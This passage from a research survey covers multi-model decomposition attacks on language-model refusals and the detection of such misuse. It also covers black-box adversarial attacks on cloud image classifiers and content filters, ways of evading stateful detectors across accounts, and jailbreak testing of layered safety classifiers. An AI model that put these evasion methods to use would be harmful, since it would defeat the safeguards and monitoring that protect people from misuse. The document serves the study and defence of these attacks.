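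The increase from 1.3% to 50.6% on GPT-5 overstates the uplift because refusals count as wrong answers, so a model that refuses nearly everything scores far below chance. The definition of uplift compares the attack with the weak model, which scored close to random guessing. If the questions have four options, as in WMDP, guessing gets about 25% right and the uplift is about 25 points. The published margins of error are about two points, but using a sample of only 50 questions can add up to seven points of error.

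Decomposing the harmful questions improves accuracy because it gets answers that the capable model would otherwise refuse to give, not because it gives the models more steps in which to work. Brown and colleagues checked this on the original WMDP questions, which capable models don't refuse, and found that decomposition lowered accuracy compared with asking directly.

Decomposition helped less in cybersecurity. Brown and colleagues attribute this partly to all the models refusing fewer cybersecurity questions when asked directly.

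### Detecting misuse across requests

A defender who examines each prompt separately sees little evidence of misuse. Brown and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 and measured its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Llama Guard 3 reached 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the parts of divided questions. After training on examples from the same attacks, it reached 0.89 and 0.76, respectively.

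The alternative is to judge the user's history, as stateful defences for image classifiers do. The simplest version examines a user's most recent requests, but it can miss revealing requests if enough harmless ones follow them. Brown and colleagues kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and had a language model judge them together. The AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard as the judge, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B.

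An AUC of 0.86 is too low for automatic bans. Such a detector might catch 45% of attackers while wrongly flagging 5% of other users. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, fewer than one in 100 flagged users would be an attacker. Brown and colleagues also found that false alarms rose sharply when attackers mixed in many harmless requests. Detection was harder in their test than in ordinary traffic because even the innocent users asked about hazardous biology, but easier because the defender had trained on the same attack.

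The defence also depends on linking all of a person's requests to one account. Brown and colleagues suggest stricter identity checks, which would make it more expensive to use many accounts. Even with these checks, a company would not see what the same person asks a competitor's model or one running on their own computer.

### Operators who use several companies' models

Companies that investigate misuse have started to find operators who use more than one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write scripts for short videos and then prompts, apparently for another company's video generator. A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to write phishing messages and researched how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) summarised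 these cases as planning with ChatGPT and carrying out the plans with other models. That summary goes further than the evidence, because OpenAI couldn't confirm which video generator the Russian operators used or whether the phishing automation happened.

The case in that report closest to decomposition involves only one identified model. ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's openly malicious requests, so the developer asked for ordinary-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI found no evidence that this gave the developer abilities unavailable from public sources. Brown and colleagues cite a similar case, an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers split their intrusions into requests that each looked plausible, and Anthropic responded partly by banning the accounts.

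In another case, an operator seems to have gone ahead without help from the model that refused. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's reports also mentioned locally run copies of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, but OpenAI doesn't establish that either was used to plan this campaign. The posts OpenAI found attracted almost no attention, and the YouTube videos had fewer than ten views each.

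AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* reports the case with the most measurable damage. A Russian-speaking criminal used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker exploited exposed login pages and weak passwords, not flaws in the product. Amazon's analysis, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls*, found that the attacker used at least two language-model providers and repeatedly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated methods.

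These reports can't show how common the practice is. Each company sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI, for example, connected one operation to an actor it had banned the year before only because Anthropic had published details of its own investigation. Each company also publishes only the cases it has detected, and has an interest in reporting that its models gave criminals nothing new.

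### Should safety be assessed for all available models together?

Jones and colleagues conclude that developers should test a new model in combination with others and repeat the tests as more models appear. The best argument for this is that the capable model's refusals don't show whether it can be misused in combination with another model. Even if a developer trained a model to refuse every harmful request and confirmed this in testing, the model could still supply the difficult part of a harmful task. Better refusal training wouldn't prevent this unless the model also refused many legitimate requests.

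An attacker can get some of the harmless parts elsewhere. The man who set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, which he could have looked up with a search engine. Withholding an answer like that would achieve little. Difficult work, such as a long, correct program, is harder to get elsewhere, and the weak models' low scores show that they could not provide all of the help themselves. However, neither study gave its weak model a search engine or a textbook in these baselines, so the measured uplift may be larger than what a real attacker would gain.

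The availability of alternatives also makes it hard to measure how much each model contributes to misuse. Suppose a weak model alone completes 5% of harmful tasks, and adding either or both of two equally capable models from different companies raises this to 40%. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing only its own model would make no difference, yet withdrawing both would bring the rate back to 5%. This is a good reason to assess the models together, though it doesn't settle which company should act.

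Another reply is that assembling the parts takes skill. The criminal in Amazon's investigation had several AI services and still failed whenever the easy methods didn't work. The malware developer in OpenAI's case could assemble code, but some of the requests suggest they already knew a lot about Windows. In the experiments, however, a weak model did the assembling, so some tasks need very little human skill. Those tasks ended with text, code or an image. A task that continues in a laboratory requires practical skills that neither study measured.

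The gains on benchmarks may also not carry over to practice. Answering a multiple-choice question is much easier than carrying out a project, and the three models that supplied the "correct" answers could all be wrong. Written instructions are hard to grade too. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that a common scoring method based on technical keywords caught only 10.5% of deliberately introduced mistakes. Even with a better scoring method, they found that training an open model on a closed model's harmless answers recovered about 40% of the gap between the two models in one hazardous field, so the models don't have to be combined at the moment of misuse.

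The replies cast doubt on the size of the risk more than on the case for joint testing. The misuse that companies have documented mostly made existing methods faster, but that can still do harm at the scale of 600 firewalls. Testing every combination would be impractical, since 100 models form 4,950 pairs and each new release adds at least another 100. A developer could cover much of the risk by pairing a new model with the strongest open model whose safeguards people have removed, then comparing the result with what that open model achieves with a search engine. The uplift measured this way may shrink as open models improve, even while total possible misuse grows, because the open model can do more of the harmful work by itself.

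## How well do these attacks work on deployed services, and what limits them?

Most success rates for attacks on image classifiers come from experiments on models running on the researchers' own computers. On a deployed service, a picture is saved in a file format and resized before it reaches the model. The service also answers more slowly, and its operator may be watching for attacks.

### What laboratory tests leave out

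Some papers report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. In *Distributed Black-box Attack*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022) asked whether such rates would hold on a cloud service and found three common mistakes in earlier tests.

The first is to alter the picture in the computer's memory and pass it straight to the model. A real client sends a file, in which pixel values are usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. A change of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 is about a quarter of one of those levels. Rounding can erase such a change, so the attacker sends the same picture twice and learns nothing. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to save space, also removes part of larger changes.

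The second mistake is to add the perturbation after resizing. Services shrink large pictures to the size their model expects, and an outsider may not know that size. Working on the shrunken version also makes the search for a perturbation easier, because a colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has 3 million values, about 20 times as many as the 224 by 224 version.

The third is to send invalid images. While it estimates gradients, the attack with both priors from *Prior Convictions* can produce images with pixel values below 0 or above 255, which a cloud service rejects.

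To avoid these mistakes, Wu and colleagues built their own cloud service, DeepAPI, around three well-known ImageNet classifiers. They attacked 1,000 photographs with ε = 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries each, and report that attacks succeed significantly less often on cloud services than on local models. The exception was SimBA, a simple attack that changes one randomly chosen pixel at a time, which succeeded only about 5% of the time in both settings. The comparison appears to use DeepAPI, so it measures the effect of file formats and resizing and can't show how well a commercial provider's own model would resist attack. A shorter version of the work, *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (2025), also concludes that attacks succeed less often on cloud services.

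Slow responses are another obstacle. A local model can answer more than 100 queries a second, while a cloud service typically takes half a second to two seconds per query. At that speed, 1,000 queries take 8 to 33 minutes, and the 2.7 million queries of the median label-only attack from 2018 would take roughly two weeks to two months.

Sending queries in parallel saves time on some services. When Wu and colleagues sent Google Cloud Vision 20 queries at once, all the answers arrived within 1.1 seconds, while a single query took 0.45 seconds. On Imagga, another commercial service, 20 simultaneous queries took 22 seconds, only about a third less than sending them one after another. Most attacks need earlier answers to choose later queries, but versions redesigned for parallel queries finished about five times as fast.

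### Results on commercial services

In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues fooled Google Cloud Vision with a single picture. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) describes itself as the first attempt at an extensive study of cloud-based image detectors. More recent attacks on Google's service, including BASES, changed the top label more than 90% of the time with few queries, but they were untargeted.

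A filter is harder to fool because the altered picture has to pass as harmless. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) attacked a commercial detector of nudity and adult content with 200 photographs. They used RayS, a label-only attack that flips the signs of rectangular blocks of the perturbation. On three laboratory tasks, versions of this attack reduced the median perturbation to 8/255. On the commercial detector, they report results at 32/255, which was noticeable but preserved the content of the pictures. They think the difference arises because pixel values are whole numbers. If a small change to the attack's direction alters the required perturbation by less than one pixel level, the attacker can't detect the improvement.

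Even tests like this one leave out part of the difficulty. The commercial interface's paying customers are expected to send it explicit pictures, so the provider doesn't punish them for it. A social network that used the same detector might suspend an account for uploading such pictures.

### Comparing attacks that start with different resources

Published attacks are hard to compare with one another because they assume different kinds of attacker. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, sorted 164 attacks on image classifiers by four questions:

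1. Can the attacker query the target before submitting the final picture?
2. Does the target return only a label, the scores of a few top classes, or all the scores?
3. How closely does the attacker's data resemble the target's training data?
4. Does the attacker have enough data to train a useful model?

When Suya and colleagues sorted the attacks this way, they found little work on attackers who have plenty of pictures that only loosely resemble the target's training data, although they consider this the more realistic case. They also found only one attack designed for services that return a few top scores, as many commercial services do.

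The sorting also reveals unfair comparisons. The developers of ODS-RGF, a hybrid attack, compared it with Square Attack, which used no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates that ODS-RGF used. They first tried an adversarial image made with the surrogates, and ran Square Attack only if that image failed to fool the target model.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
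|---|---|---|
| Square Attack without surrogates | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after a transfer attempt | 100% | 117 |

The supposedly weaker attack then needed less than a tenth of the queries. Trying transfer first had been proposed in print before ODS-RGF, so the ODS-RGF paper could have included this comparison. An average of 117 queries suggests that most pictures fooled the target before the search began. If so, the result depends heavily on how similar the surrogates were to the target.

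### Counting the attacker's own computing time

Researchers usually compare transfer attacks after a fixed number of steps on the surrogates, often 10 for untargeted attacks and 40 for targeted ones. Suya and colleagues argue that an attacker has no reason to stop there. When they ran the targeted attack MIDI-FGSM for longer, its success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80%. The longer run still took less time than 40 steps of a slower attack, Admix-FGSM. SMI-FGSM did slightly better than MIDI-FGSM after the same number of steps, but each step took nearly twice as long, so MIDI-FGSM did better in the same amount of time.

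The attacker also needs to know when to stop, and the surrogates are a poor guide. In these tests, pictures fooled the surrogates almost immediately, while success on the target kept rising. But on an adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps, even though the loss on the surrogates kept improving. The best stopping point therefore depends on the target, which the attacker can't inspect. A researcher who picks it after seeing the results gives the attack an advantage it wouldn't have in practice.

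For attacks that query the target, Suya and colleagues recommend reporting local running time alongside the number of queries. On average, a BASES attack on VGG-19 sends only three queries but takes nearly a minute. If the service answers each query in one second, an attack that sends 40 queries with almost no preparation finishes sooner.

### Why some queries cost more than others

Counting all queries equally makes sense if the service charges a fixed fee. A filter works differently, because a user who uploads a harmless picture has nothing to fear, while one whose picture is flagged as forbidden may lose the account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore propose the cost

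Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the filter flags, c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the additional cost of a flag.

Label-only attacks perform badly by this measure. In tests on an ImageNet classifier, where the original class counted as the forbidden one, between 50% and 84% of the queries in each attack were flagged. This happens because the attacks work at the decision boundary, where roughly half of all small random changes land on the wrong side.

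An attacker can reduce the number of flags by sending more queries. Suppose the boundary lies on a line of 1,000 small steps from an accepted picture to the original. Bisection finds it with about ten queries, of which about half are flagged. Moving from the accepted end one step at a time can take up to 1,000 queries, but only the last one is flagged. Searching from the accepted end in large steps, then in small steps within the last large one, takes at most about 63 queries and two flags.

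Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt RayS on this principle and ran both versions against the commercial detector. To reach a median perturbation of 32/255, the original needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, and the new version needed 311, with 79 flagged. (The paper gives the increase in total queries as 21%, but these counts imply 38%.) Which attack is cheaper depends on the additional cost of a flag. With the basic cost of a query set to 1, the totals are:

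| Additional cost of a flag | Original RayS | Version with fewer flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 225 | 311 |
| 1 | 397 | 390 |
| 10 | 1,945 | 1,101 |
| 1,000 | 172,225 | 79,311 |

The new version sends 86 more queries but triggers 93 fewer flags, so it costs less overall if each flag adds more than about 0.92 times the basic cost of a query, as almost any penalty would.

Avoiding flags takes far more queries for ℓ2 attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues modified HopSkipJump to reduce flags on ImageNet by a factor of about 1.6, but the number of unflagged queries grew more than 1,400-fold. The median attack would send over 1.1 million queries to avoid about 340 flags, which is worthwhile only if avoiding one flag is worth more than roughly 3,300 ordinary queries to the attacker. At half a second per answer, the attack would take more than six days.

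To estimate real penalties, the researchers looked at the published rules of two social networks. Meta restricted an account for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but allowed 1,000 photographs in an album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day. From this, they estimated that a flagged query is between 1,000 and 10,000 times as damaging to an attacker as an ordinary one. Under Meta's rules, an attacker who moves to a new account after every seven flags would need about 25 accounts per picture with the original RayS and 12 with the new version. This is an informed guess, since neither company reveals how its filters react to many similar pictures.

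### How stateful detection works

The penalties above apply to single pictures that a filter flags. A service can also look for the pattern of an attack, since a query attack sends many versions of the same picture. According to Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, a typical stateful defence handles each query as follows:

1. It reduces the picture to a fingerprint, a short summary that changes little when the picture changes little.
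2. It compares the fingerprint with those of earlier queries in a store and adds the new one.
3. If the similarity passes a threshold, it rejects the query or bans the account. Otherwise, the classifier answers as usual.

Blacklight, one of the best-known defences, rounds a picture's pixel values and divides the picture into many segments. It computes a hash (a short code) for each segment and keeps 50 of these hashes. Altering a few pixels changes only the hashes of the segments that contain them. With a threshold of 25, a new picture that shares 42 hashes with a stored one counts as a repeat, while an unrelated photograph would normally share none.

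Feng and colleagues compare four published defences:

| Defence | Store | Closest earlier queries compared | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSD | One per account | 50 | Ban the account |
| Blacklight | Shared by all accounts | 1 | Reject the query |
| PIHA | Shared by all accounts | 1 | Reject the query |
| IIoT-SDA (for malware) | One per account | 11 | Reject the query |

False alarms depend partly on how many similar earlier queries a defence needs to see. OSD averages the distance to 50 earlier pictures, so two similar holiday photographs don't trigger it, whereas Blacklight needs only one match. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that innocent customers may also send series of similar pictures, such as stills from a security camera. It also describes boundary detection, which instead looks for a series of queries whose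 two highest class scores are nearly equal. This doesn't depend on the pictures being similar, but the attack may be close to success by the time its queries reach the boundary.

### Adaptive attackers

Blacklight's developers reported that none of the attacks they tested succeeded. Feng and colleagues then tested attackers who adapted to the defence, and the best attacks' success rates rose from almost zero to almost 100% against each of the four defences, on several datasets. Each rejection or ban gives the attacker information about how the detector measures similarity, so the detector becomes a second oracle beside the classifier it protects.

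Other groups have also found that adaptive attacks can evade these defenses, so a high detection rate on standard attacks is weak evidence of security. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same adaptive strategy succeeded 77.63% of the time against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. In the 2026 work on label-only attacks, Liu and colleagues found that Blacklight detected between 95% and 100% of the competing attacks but never detected a version of their own attack that they had adapted to it.

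Li and colleagues propose judging whole sequences of queries. Their system builds a graph by linking each new query to the most similar earlier ones. Ordinary queries form scattered points and small clusters, while an attack forms a tree because it repeatedly tries many variations of one picture before moving to the next. A statistical test first rules out most innocent queries, and a neural network then examines the shape of the remaining graphs. This reduced the adaptive strategy's success rate to 4.08%. But that strategy predates the system and targeted defences that compare single queries. Given what happened to Blacklight, the figure is best treated as provisional until someone designs an attack specifically for this system.

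The system also raised false alarms on only 0.04% of queries. At that rate, a service that answers 10 million queries a day would still raise about 4,000 false alarms. Whether this is acceptable depends on how the service responds to an alarm, because a customer can retry a rejected query but may leave if wrongly banned.

### Storage, accounts and queries nobody sees

A store of query hashes has to be cleared periodically because it can't grow forever. At 32 bytes per hash, 50 hashes for each of 10 million daily queries would fill 16 gigabytes a day. Blacklight's developers assume a daily reset and estimate that an attacker who waited for each one would need about three years for the fastest successful attack, or roughly 1,100 queries at one a day. That estimate is out of date, because the untargeted label-only attack by Liu and colleagues needed a median of only 39 queries on an undefended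 ImageNet classifier. At one query a day, that would take less than six weeks, which might be acceptable even though three years would be too long for most attackers.

An attacker can defeat a defence that stores each account's queries separately by spreading queries over many accounts. A store shared across accounts prevents this, but it also matches innocent users with each other, such as two strangers who upload the same news photograph. Banning either of them would be unfair, which is one reason to reject the query instead. However, an attacker whose query is rejected keeps the account and can learn from the rejection.

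Li and colleagues assume that switching accounts costs an attacker almost nothing, while Debenedetti and colleagues treat new accounts as the main expense. Both can be right, because the cost depends on how carefully a service verifies its users' identities.

A provider's store of past queries doesn't include the ones an attacker sends to surrogate models. An attacker who prepares an image on surrogates sends the target only one query, so there is no series to detect. Hybrid attacks such as BASES often need only a few more queries. Training a substitute from scratch is easier to notice. If the target is a filter, the attacker must also submit forbidden examples to learn how it labels them.

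Providers don't see each other's traffic. A company that sells access to one model through several cloud platforms would have to combine the platforms' records to recognise an attack spread across them. If the attacker tests pictures on a competitor's similar model, the target's provider has no record of those tests.

### Rate limits, coarser outputs and identity checks

A rate limit mainly stops attacks that need many queries. At 100 queries a day, a targeted label-only attack that needs 10,000 queries takes 100 days, while an untargeted attack that needs the median 39 queries finishes on the first day. Using twelve accounts would shorten the targeted attack to just over eight days. Sending queries in parallel helps less, because it saves waiting time but the limit is on the number of queries.

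Returning less information has a similar effect. In Suya and colleagues' comparison of targeted attacks, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks that saw all the scores almost always succeeded. Returning the label with a single score might be a compromise, since the attacks known so far make poor use of that score. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to this setting, and it clearly beat the only earlier attack designed for it, but a label-only attack, which ignored the score, mostly did better. Since having the score can't make an attacker worse off, better attacks probably exist. Hiding scores does little against untargeted attacks, which now often succeed within dozens of label queries. Honest customers may also need the scores to decide which answers to trust.

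Identity checks make the other measures more effective because they make each additional account harder to get. None of these studies measured the size of this effect, though Debenedetti and colleagues come closest with their estimate that an attacker needs 12 or 25 accounts per picture. Opening that many accounts is an inconvenience if each requires only an email address, but if each requires an identity document, the attacker needs at least a dozen documents and leaves a record with each. Strict checks also take time and privacy from honest users, so they are easier to justify for access to a model with dangerous capabilities than for a service that labels holiday photographs.

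### Layered classifiers for language models

Language model providers can add separate classifiers that check requests and replies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes four versions of such a system, which Anthropic developed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each classifier learns from synthetic examples based on a constitution, a written set of rules about what is allowed.

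The first version used one classifier to check the request and another to check the reply alone. The second checked the reply together with the request, which was more robust but used 50% more computation. The third used a small classifier to screen all traffic and a larger one to check the roughly 10% that the small one flagged. The last replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which adds almost no computation because it is a weighted sum of numbers the protected model has already computed. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combined the two scores.

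Combining the two worked better than combining two separate classifiers because their errors were less alike. So dissimilar detectors help a defender for much the same reason that dissimilar surrogates help an attacker.

Anthropic tested the systems by paying people to look for jailbreaks that worked on eight dangerous questions. A jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions at least half as fully as a model without safeguards, as scored by a judge model.

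| Version | Computing cost relative to the oldest | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Request and reply together | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

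The fall in cost is the clearest result. Part of it came from newer underlying models and better engineering, which alone made the larger classifier three times cheaper.

The evidence on robustness is weaker because the counts are small. If the newest version were exactly as vulnerable as the oldest, testers would expect to find 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts and would have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests also differed in which Claude model was protected, and some differed in their questions and rewards. All three newer versions had lower vulnerability rates than the oldest, so a real improvement is likely, but the ranking among the three is uncertain.

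The refusal rate improved less than the paper's main comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare the newest version's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for an earlier system, but in their own table the oldest version refused 0.073% and two of the others refused less than the newest. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, 0.05% means 5,000 refusals. Some of the refused requests may have been dangerous, so the refusal rate isn't the same as a false-alarm rate.

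Evading a classifier can also make the model's answers less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two evasion methods with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and to 32.3% with the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They warn that the large difference between the two methods suggests attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

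In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that made the newest version answer all eight questions in half the detail of an unprotected model. Paid testers also found none for the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The eight questions don't test the covert misuse in Brown and colleagues' benchmark, where a classifier that judges one exchange at a time has little to detect.
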